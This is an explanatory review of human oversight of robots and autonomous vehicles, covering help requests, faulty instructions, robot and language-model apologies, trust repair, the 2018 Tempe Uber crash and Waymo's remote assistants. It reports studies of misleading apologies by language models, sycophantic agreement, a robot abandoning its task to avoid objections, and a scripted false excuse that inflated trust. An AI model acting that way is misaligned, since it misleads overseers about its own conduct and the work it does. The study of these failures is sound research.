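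A robot can ask too often because its reward leaves out the burden of interruptions. The off-switch game assumes no penalty for asking the person, and Garber and colleagues point to a 2022 proof by Freedman and Gleave that its main results need this assumption. If the household robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, asking a reliable owner raises the expected value from 9.78 to 9.9, which isn't worthwhile if each interruption carries a penalty of 1. If the robot is only 60% sure, asking adds 4.8 and is clearly worthwhile. A robot whose reward ignores interruptions will ask in both cases.

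Training that rewards agreement could lead a robot to follow mistaken orders. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of language models trained to act, explains that human raters often prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model then endorses the user's errors. By analogy, a robot trained on its supervisor's approval could in principle learn to carry out a bad instruction because objecting had lowered its reward, though this remains a conjecture. A direct test would give some wrong orders to two policies, one rewarded for obeying and the other rewarded only for the task.

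### Do trained robots ask too often?

The best recent evidence on asking comes from Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. They trained a program to decide when Spot, a four-legged robot exploring by itself, should alert its supervisor. Each step earns 1 if the robot has covered new ground and loses 1 if it hasn't. If the supervisor responds to an alert and the robot then makes progress, the alert earns

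1 + 10/(1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the area gained. That comes to between 6 and 11 points, while an alert the robot didn't need costs only 1.

One might expect a reward like this to produce a robot that asks constantly. Twenty people, most of them novices, supervised Spot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed a fixed rule, sending an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found nothing new for 10 seconds.

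| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned program sent fewer alerts than the rule and timed them better, although more than a third were still unproductive. People's trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between sessions. The generous reward may have done no harm partly because the program controlled only the alerts. It learned from logs of simulated missions and had no influence on the driving, so it couldn't learn that getting stuck leads to a highly rewarded rescue. A policy that controlled both the driving and the alerts might learn this.

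*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning asked more questions than agents trained by imitation. Their success rate fell as the number of questions rose from 1 to 10, then recovered somewhat between 10 and 15. Tasks that call for more questions are also harder, so the drop doesn't show that the agents asked too many.

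Relying on a helper can make a robot perform worse. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared learners that can consult an existing controller, and deliberately made some of the controllers worse. Methods that hand over from the controller to the learner during training collapsed when the controller was badly tuned at deployment. Another method did worse than learning without a controller, even though its controller was about as good as an unaided learner could become. No method was best throughout. The controllers were programs, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm a bad adviser can do than of how robots treat people.

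### Do they follow mistaken orders?

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight vision-language-action models faulty instructions in simulation. The instructions contradicted themselves, named an absent object, misdescribed the scene or required something physically impossible. The models completed 78.7% to 99.0% of their tasks when the instructions were valid. Given faulty versions of these instructions, they still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of attempts. When they failed, they often began as if nothing were wrong. Over the first 20 movements, every model's average similarity to its normal path was above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

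Adding an instruction to check for such faults and hold back didn't reliably help. With it, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often when the task instruction was faulty, but 20.2 points less often when the task instruction was valid.

A robot that is told to "pick up the mug" when there is no mug, and picks up the usual bowl instead, is not obeying anyone, though its behaviour resembles blind obedience. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) attributes such behaviour to training data in which each scene appears with only a few tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the scene and largely ignore the words.

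Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether such models use a supervisor's advice. They collected failed attempts in simulation, had another model write a correction for each, and reran the attempt with the correction added to the instruction. They also reran it with the opposite advice. Three general-purpose models recovered from 12.8% of 390 failures with the right advice and from 11.8% with the wrong advice. Retrying with only a different random seed worked in 28.2% of cases, but the runs with advice kept the seed that had already failed, so the comparison between right and wrong advice is the fairer one. When a monitoring model gave the robots step-by-step instructions throughout, their success rate fell by 12.9 percentage points.

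Park and colleagues suspect the cause is training on one unchanging instruction per episode. After they trained models on descriptions of each stage of a movement, the robots moved in the corrected direction in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%. Chance would give 50%. Their task success did not consistently improve.

The problem measured with spoken orders is currently closer to robots ignoring them than to robots learning to defer, since a policy that behaves the same whether advice is good or bad isn't deferring to the adviser. That may change as training makes robots more responsive to language, because a robot that reliably follows corrections will also follow wrong ones unless it learns to tell the difference.

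Some groups already train for this. The system in *RationalVLA* (2025) learned from more than 14,000 examples that included defective instructions. A real robot arm running it rejected such instructions and went on to the next task. Navigating agents may search endlessly for an object that isn't there or settle for something similar. *VLN-NF* (2026) requires them to explore and then report that they haven't found the object.

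A refusal also has to be acceptable to the person who gave the order. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people rate a robot whose supervisor has told it to carry a crate loaded beyond its rated capacity. The robot either lifts the crate anyway, refuses and expresses worry about the danger, or explains that it can't lift the crate safely and offers to bring a dolly. The offer of a dolly gives the supervisor a safe way to move the crate and leaves the decision with them.

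## Apologies after failure: an apologising agent and studies of trust

A robot can refuse an order or offer an alternative only if it recognises the problem in advance. Often neither the robot nor its supervisor does, and the supervisor objects only after the harm has occurred. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built an agent that responds to such objections with an apology. The agent acknowledges the unwanted effect, explains which of its actions caused it, and changes its priorities to make a repeat less likely.

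### How the apologising agent works

The agent is a simulated household robot in a living room laid out as a grid. It has to collect some rubbish and bring it home, and on the way it may push a table out of place or run over the cat's tail. The program keeps separate scores for the task, the table and the cat. The robot earns 50 points on the task score for finishing and loses one for every step. It loses 50 on the table score if it leaves the table out of place, and 50 on the cat score if it disturbs the cat.

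During training, the robot learns how its actions affect each score. After that, its value estimates stay fixed, and an apology changes only a set of thresholds, one for each score. The robot first tries to bring every score up to its threshold, in the order task, table, cat. If two routes meet the thresholds equally well, it compares their actual scores, again starting with the task.

Suppose the robot can choose between two routes:

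| Route | Task | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, over the cat's tail | 47 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 steps, pushing the table aside | −50 | −50 | 0 |

Both routes meet thresholds of −1000, −50 and −50, so the robot takes the short one for its higher task score. If the cat's threshold rises to 0, the short route no longer meets it, and the robot takes the long one. If the task's threshold were 35, the robot would still take the short route, because the long one would miss that threshold and the task comes first.

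After every step, the program checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for an unwanted effect that has just occurred, such as the table moving, and attributes the upset to the corresponding objective. It then fills in an apology template and adjusts the thresholds to put that objective first, while keeping the priority of objectives it has already apologised for. If the same thing happens again, the robot tells the user that it can't improve any further.

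The user in these experiments is also a program, set to object to events involving the table, the cat, both or neither. It registers displeasure only when one of those events occurs, and the robot always detects that displeasure. Harland and colleagues left the harder problem of recognising displeasure in a person's face or voice for later.

### What the apologies changed

The researchers used two room layouts in which the robot could not finish the task without disturbing either the table or the cat. They trained ten robots for each layout, and each made ten attempts with apologies switched on, starting from eight different threshold settings.

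The method worked best in the layout where the cat was harder to avoid than the table. The robots at first disturbed the cat in every attempt from six of the eight settings. With a user who minded only about the cat, the ten robots made ten apologies in total, all correct. Afterwards they never disturbed the cat and instead displaced the table every time.

In the other layout the table was harder to avoid. With a user who cared about the table, the share of attempts that left it in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points from four of the settings, but the share in which the robot brought the rubbish home fell by 70 points. The robot had mostly learned to protect the table by not doing its job, sometimes by repeating a useless movement for 1,000 steps. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable that a robot can give up its task when the harm would be serious, but few owners would want it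 to do so to protect a table.

The robot also blamed the wrong thing. In the same layout, with a user who cared only about the cat, its accuracy was 29% from two of the settings and 8% from two others. Harland and colleagues suspect the cause was the robot's less consistent behaviour in this layout. The table and the cat were also close together, and because the robot blamed whatever had just changed, it couldn't separate two changes that happened at once.

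They suggest that the robot could ask the user whether an apology was justified. It could also consider times when the same effect upset nobody. If the robot has moved the table 20 times in front of a calm user, moving it probably isn't what upset them on the 21st.

### How people respond to apologies

Harland and colleagues studied how an apology changes a robot, with no person there to hear it. Most other experiments on apologies belong to research on trust repair, which covers anything a machine says or does after a failure to restore people's willingness to rely on it. In these experiments, the robot fails and speaks according to a script, and researchers study how the apology affects people.

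*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) compared apologies with denials. Eighty-two people each played a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilise the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it in the third round. With half the players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with the rest it gloated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

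In the next round the players received a power-up of their own. They could use it to immobilise the robot, although another option usually earned more points. The share who immobilised the robot was:

| | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had claimed a mistake | 14% | 29% |
| Robot had gloated | 30% | 60% |

Both the apology and the claim of a mistake made retaliation less likely, though the claim's effect had disappeared by the players' next power-up. After the game, players who had heard the robot claim a mistake gave it an average trust score of 3.54 out of 7 if it had apologised and 2.73 if it had denied pressing the button. Among players who had heard it gloat, trust scores were no higher after an apology than after a denial. Every robot said something after the round, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology is better than silence.

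Experiments on whether a robot's apology repairs trust have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* reviewed seven earlier studies of robot apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that an apology lowered trust.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency study by Robinette and colleagues in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it tried to repair their trust only after its failure was over.

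Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, followed trust through a whole sequence of events. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks for a small wall and, in a separate task, reported how many bricks were left in storage. In each task it succeeded once and failed once. After the failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100:

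| | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Participants' trust averaged 65.3 before they had worked with the robot. In the delivery task, trust fell by 19.5 points and recovered by 8.6, or 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered by 38% of the loss. Every participant heard the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the passing of time or from answering the same questions again.

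In the participants' more detailed ratings for the delivery task, the robot's warmth rose to the high 70s after the apology, above its starting point. Ratings of its competence had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. People seem to have liked the robot again while still doubting that it could do the job, which is reasonable when a robot has apologised but not yet succeeded.

### When the robot fails again

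A robot in training fails many times, so the effects of a second and third apology matter more to a supervisor than the effect of the first. Esterwood and Robert used a simulated warehouse in which a robot picks ten boxes and a person checks their serial numbers. The robot brings the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each error it apologises, denies the error, explains it, promises to do better or stays silent, and it responds the same way all three times.

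In an experiment with 100 participants, the type of response made a significant difference to trust only after the second error. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) reports another experiment with this task, in which none of the four spoken responses fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three errors. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst.

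Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, looked at whether the robot recognises its own failure. Fifty-four people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper on nothing. Each participant saw three kinds of reaction:

- **No awareness:** the robot carried on as if nothing had happened.
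- **Partial awareness:** it apologised, admitted that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary.
- **Full awareness:** it apologised and named the failure, and corrected a misplaced piece or a missed grasp itself.

Trust was 6.66 out of 7 before the first failure and 5.69 after it, and changed little after the second and third. When the robot misplaced a piece or missed its grasp, people trusted it more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. When it froze, its reaction made no reliable difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people took the pause for ordinary processing time, so an apology only drew attention to a failure they might otherwise have overlooked.

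The full reaction combined an apology, an explanation and usually a repair, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered to people. But the full reaction did not do reliably better than the partial one. A robot that noticed a problem without knowing what it was gained about as much trust as one that identified the problem and fixed it.

### Apologising without changing

A robot apologises too readily if it then repeats the error, if it didn't make the error, or if the apology wins back more trust than the robot's performance justifies.

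Harland and colleagues produced a clear case of the first fault. In the layout where the cat was harder to avoid, they gave the robot a user who cared about both the table and the cat. The robot repeatedly kept the table in place, ran over the cat's tail and apologised. It apologised in all 800 attempts with this user, and 99% of its apologies were accurate. It had identified the problem correctly but had learned no behaviour that would satisfy the user on both counts.

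This robot was at least built to tell the user that it couldn't improve, whereas a promise to improve may make matters worse. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot failed twice. Trust fell further when the robot had promised to do better after the first failure than when it had not responded to it.

Language models can also apologise without changing their behaviour. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

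The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's message and then chose its next move. When a model learned that it had defected against a cooperating partner and apologised for this, its next move was to cooperate in:

- 99% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 96% for GPT-5.5
- 73% for Claude Opus 4.8
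- 48% for Mistral Large 3

Claude cooperated in only 41% of the trials in which it did not apologise, so its apology was some indication of what it would do next. Mistral's apology could be misleading, because after both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of trials if it apologised and 94% if it didn't.

In a second experiment, a model could take on some of its partner's penalty points when it apologised, but models that did so sometimes defected again. After defecting, Mistral took on points in all 30 trials, then defected again in 12. Claude took on points in 14 of 30 trials and defected again in nine of those. GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 trials and Gemini in eight, and both cooperated every time after doing so.

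These figures don't show that apologising caused a model to cooperate or defect. The researchers also supplied the history, so the models were apologising for choices they had not made. Still, the experiment is relevant to a robot that uses a language model to speak and a separate policy to move. Unless something connects the two, the robot can apologise fluently without its policy changing. Harland and colleagues avoid this by having the same procedure write the apology and change the thresholds.

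### Apologising for an error that did not occur

An unnecessary apology does harm if the robot then changes behaviour that was sound. The tests by Harland and colleagues could not reveal this, because their simulated user, unlike real people, never became upset about anything other than the robot's behaviour.

Suppose a robot moves a chair on every run, and its owner doesn't mind. On each run, there is a 5% chance that something unrelated, such as a phone call, annoys her just as the chair moves. A robot that attributes her annoyance to whatever has just changed will then apologise for moving the chair. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the chair keeps its new priority afterwards, as in Harland and colleagues' method, a single coincidence will make the robot take the longer route on every later run.

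The supervisor may also be mistaken about the robot. Suppose an arm makes 100 attempts to insert a plug, and its supervisor objects to 80% of the bad attempts and 10% of the good ones. When the arm succeeds half the time, it receives 40 justified objections and five mistaken ones. When it succeeds 90% of the time, it receives eight justified objections and nine mistaken ones. Accepting every objection therefore does more harm as the robot improves, because most of the attempts it then corrects were already right.

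Ufeoshi and colleagues report that when Mistral learned it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised in all 30 trials of the basic version, although its partner was at fault. Both copies then defected in every trial. Defecting can be a sensible response to a partner's defection, so the change of behaviour was not necessarily a mistake, but the apology misdescribed what had happened. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologised in this situation.

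They also cite research showing that language models often apologise superficially or abandon their stated positions to satisfy a user's immediate feedback. A robot with this tendency would be worse off than one that merely obeys a mistaken order, because it would also treat the order as evidence that its earlier behaviour was wrong.

One safeguard is to make the robot check its records before it concedes an error. If the supervisor objects that the arm pushed too hard, but the force sensor shows that it stayed within its limit, the robot should report the reading and ask what was wrong. It should still stop while it asks, since it can accept an interruption without agreeing that it made an error.

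### Winning back trust that performance does not justify

In the game by Sebo and colleagues, the robot broke the same promise to every player. Among players who heard an apology, those who were also told it had made a mistake gave it a trust score of 3.54, compared with 2.88 among those it had gloated to. The program had chosen the move in advance, so the extra trust came from a false claim that the robot had pressed the wrong button. Sebo and colleagues warn that such framing can mislead people about what a robot can do and what it intends.

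In the delivery task in the study by Naderi and colleagues, trust after the apology returned to its level before anyone had worked with the robot. Nothing about the robot had changed since its failure, so trust can rise by 8.6 points without any new evidence that the robot works. This doesn't prove that participants trusted it too much, because nobody had worked out how much trust it deserved. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology, though five people are too few to draw much from.

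In their review *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) note that relying too much on a system can put its users at risk. During training, an operator who trusts an arm too much may look away or keep a hand off the controls. The next time the arm bends a connector, it then does more damage than it would have if it had not apologised. Researchers who measure an apology's success by how much it raises trust would count this misplaced trust as a good result.

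A better measure is whether people's reliance follows the robot's performance. After an apology, they should rely on the robot more if it has corrected the fault and no more than before if it hasn't. A test would need at least two robots that give the same apology, with only one improving afterwards. The experiments by Sebo, Naderi and Esterwood, each with colleagues, all used scripted failures, so they can't show whether people would notice the difference.

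### An apology that the next trial can test

The best reason for a robot to apologise is to tell the supervisor what it thinks went wrong, so that the supervisor can correct the diagnosis. In their review, Harland and colleagues call this the informative function of an apology, alongside comforting the person and showing that the offender accepts a shared standard. For example, the simulated robot blamed the table when the user was distressed about the cat. A silent change of thresholds would have hidden this error, but if the robot says it is sorry about the table, a person can reply that the cat was the cause.

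In the puzzle study, participants whose robot ignored its failure reported not knowing whether to help. One of them watched the robot misplace a piece and began to doubt their own analysis of the puzzle.

A true explanation can also help trust to recover. *When Robots Say No* (not the overloaded-crate study with the same main title) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that once declined to help. The robot told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell to between 4 and 5 out of 10 in both groups. By the end it had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without. The robot really was helping someone, so the explanation gave people a good reason to trust it again.

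An apology should name the event, the suspected cause and an observable change in behaviour, so that a supervisor can check it. "I'm sorry, I'll do better next time" doesn't meet this standard. In the warehouse task, the robot promised to get the right box next time, and it did so every time it made the promise before the last box. Its errors came only on every third turn, so the promise seemed to hold for two boxes although nothing had changed.

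A robot arm might instead report, "I pushed while the connector was tilted. Next time I will straighten it before I push." The supervisor can test this apology by using the reset to put the connector back at the same angle and watching what the arm does. If the arm pushes without straightening the connector, the apology has failed the test, even if the plug happens to go in.

One attempt can show whether the arm changed its behaviour, but not whether the change helped. An unchanged arm that fails 30% of the time would still succeed on its next attempt 70% of the time, and nine times in a row about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). It therefore takes roughly nine straight successes before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The supervisor should also check what else has changed, since Harland and colleagues' robot kept its promise about the table mainly by leaving the rubbish where it was.

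A robot that can't identify what it did wrong should report what it detected and ask for help, without naming a cause or promising a change. The supervisor can't test such an apology on the next trial, but at least knows that the fault is still there.

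## Watching a self-driving car: the Tempe crash and Waymo's remote assistants

A supervisor who doubts that a robot arm has corrected its fault can put the connector back and test it again. When a self-driving car fails on a public road, its supervisor may have only a few seconds to notice and step in. Uber put a person in the driver's seat of each test car to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and staff in distant offices help when a car sends a request.

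### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

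| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | alternately vehicle and unknown object | standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | standing still, then riding along the next lane |
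| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency, one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | bicycle | alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash but predicted her path incorrectly. It based each prediction on an object's type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects and did not identify any of them as crossing.

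Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard again, and the operator could take over, although she got no signal that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

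The wait probably mattered less than the software's earlier four-second delay. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

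Uber's Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

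### What the operator was doing

With the Volvo's automatic braking switched off and Uber's software delaying its response, avoiding the crash depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. Video from inside the car shows she looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer too late to make any difference, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

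The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, the street lights were adequate, and nothing blocked the view.

The recordings also show that, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the software signalled that it was disengaging. If she had needed three seconds again, an alarm at the start of the one-second wait would have come too late for her to take over before impact. So would the Volvo's own collision warning, which in the simulation came 2.5 seconds before impact. An alarm at first detection would have left her 2.6 seconds after taking over, just enough to stop, but nothing at that point would have triggered one. This single takeover in calm conditions is only a rough guide to an emergency, in which people may react faster or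 do the wrong thing.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber sent two people out in each car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one with a laptop to record anything unusual. After fitting a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, so it could run more cars with the same staff.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also left nobody else in the car to watch the road or remind the operator of the job. The operator probably wouldn't have watched television with a colleague in the next seat.

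Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. With so few checks, Uber probably missed others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator, who had completed the route 73 times in a self-driving car and had received an award for her overall performance.

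The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible solely for safety. The investigators also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

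The same report states that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Uber's reliance on a single operator whom no one supervised deserves more weight than its listing as a contributing factor suggests. Streaming a show is much worse than a lapse of attention, but Uber could have expected it because it had already caught 18 operators with their phones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

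*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial processes, had described this kind of arrangement 35 years earlier. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

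Taking over is a separate problem because manual skill fades without practice. An experienced process operator can change a setting with a few well-judged actions, but after a long spell of monitoring may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

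The Tempe crash supports the argument about monitoring. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the operator had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. The NTSB cites earlier research in which people became worse at detecting a system's failures as they became rarer. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents.

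But the operator started the show around the time the trip began, and her longest look away came about a quarter of an hour into the drive. This differs from the vigilance experiments, in which attention faded over half an hour. If she looked away because of complacency, she had become complacent on earlier trips.

The crash is poor evidence about skill because the operator never had time to use any. Investigators found that her training and driving experience did not contribute to the crash.

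### Remedies

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes to how it supervised its cars. The evidence for them is uneven.

Uber put a second person back in the car, restoring the redundancy that the NTSB had criticised it for removing. But the investigators had no measurements of how much better two people watch than one.

Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and sends the video to a supervisor. The Tempe operator would probably have set it off many times. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The camera tracks where the eyes are pointed, so it would not detect someone who watches the road while thinking about something else.

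Shorter shifts would not have prevented this crash. Uber later cut its driving limit from ten hours to four, with a break after two, but the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Shorter shifts may still help tired operators, but if attention lasts half an hour, two hours without a break is too long.

Another common proposal is to give the monitor something to do. Uber's operators already had to record unusual events on the tablet and keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. In the last 19 minutes, the Tempe operator had nothing to record and didn't touch the tablet. A more frequent task would have kept her busier but also taken her eyes off the road more often. Bainbridge discusses the older practice of making plant operators keep a log, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing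 what they are.

To preserve skill, she proposes letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. Simulators help with known faults, but nobody can program one to produce an unforeseen fault.

The strongest evidence is for giving the car a second automatic safeguard. Uber worked with Volvo to keep the factory-fitted emergency braking switched on, and removed the one-second wait. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation shows that Uber fixed the faults it knew about, but an operator would still have to deal with the others.

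### Waymo's assistants

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its "remote assistance agents" don't monitor any car or group of cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and a computer system passes it to an available agent trained for that kind of question. The agent may, for example, check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent answers within seconds and then returns to the pool.

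This is a form of robot-gated takeover, except that the person only gives advice and the car keeps driving. It largely avoids the vigilance problem, since an agent always has a specific question to answer. Agents can also log out when they are tired, and the system gives their work to somebody else, so long shifts are less of a concern than in Uber's cars, though they may still matter. The trucking company Aurora told Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's spend about seven and a half hours at their desks.

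Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo publishes the number on duty and the fleet size in its letter and in *Advice, not control* (2026), but treats the ratio of agents to cars as confidential. Dividing the fleet size by the number on duty gives about 43 cars per agent, compared with one operator per car at Uber. The number of cars on the road per agent must be lower, because some of the fleet is parked or charging.

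The ratio is a poor measure of how much help the cars need. Measuring that would require knowing how often they request help and how often the answer changes what they do. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo's letter does state that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers, but nobody outside the company can check either claim.

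Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together more important than whether Waymo's remote assistants count as drivers. That seems right. Even a rare request could be dangerous if the assistant answers it wrongly, while frequent requests would do little harm if most were about whether the seats were clean.

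### Who overrides whom

The operator of Uber's test car could always switch off the software by touching the wheel or the brake. In an emergency, the software held back its own response so that the operator could act.

Waymo's remote agents can suggest a path, but the car checks it against what its sensors detect and may reject it. Waymo describes a case in which the car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The agent's view lags slightly, typically by 150 milliseconds one way for the US centres and 250 for those abroad, so the car can better judge whether the way is clear.

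Tesla gives its staff more power. According to its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla's remote operators can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla justifies remote driving on the grounds that it saves time, since a stranded car would otherwise have to wait for someone to come and move it.

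Waymo has a more limited tool for the same problem. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. When Waymo wrote its letter, nobody had used this tool outside training. Bainbridge's warning about unpractised skills applies, because the first real use will involve a car stopped in fast traffic. Waymo retrains and recertifies all its agents every six months, which is roughly the remedy she proposed.

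The ability to reject advice protects a car only if it can detect that the advice is bad. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that could not do so and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can compare a suggested path with its own view of the road, but when it requests help because it can't identify something, it has much less to compare the answer with.

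The case also shows that human error can still affect a car without a driver. The assistant who gave the wrong answer was a long way from the bus and may have had only seconds to look at it. Markey's office asks whether that person held a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local licence and trains them in US road rules, but the office objects that this doesn't replace passing a US test. Even a US licence and a faster connection might not have prevented the mistake, since people with both also misread scenes.

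### When many cars ask at once

A shared pool of assistants works well as long as the cars request help at different times. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 8,400 requests an hour, enough for each of 3,000 cars to send one about every 21 minutes. If the cars send requests less often than that, most will get a prompt answer, since the cars will usually need help at different times.

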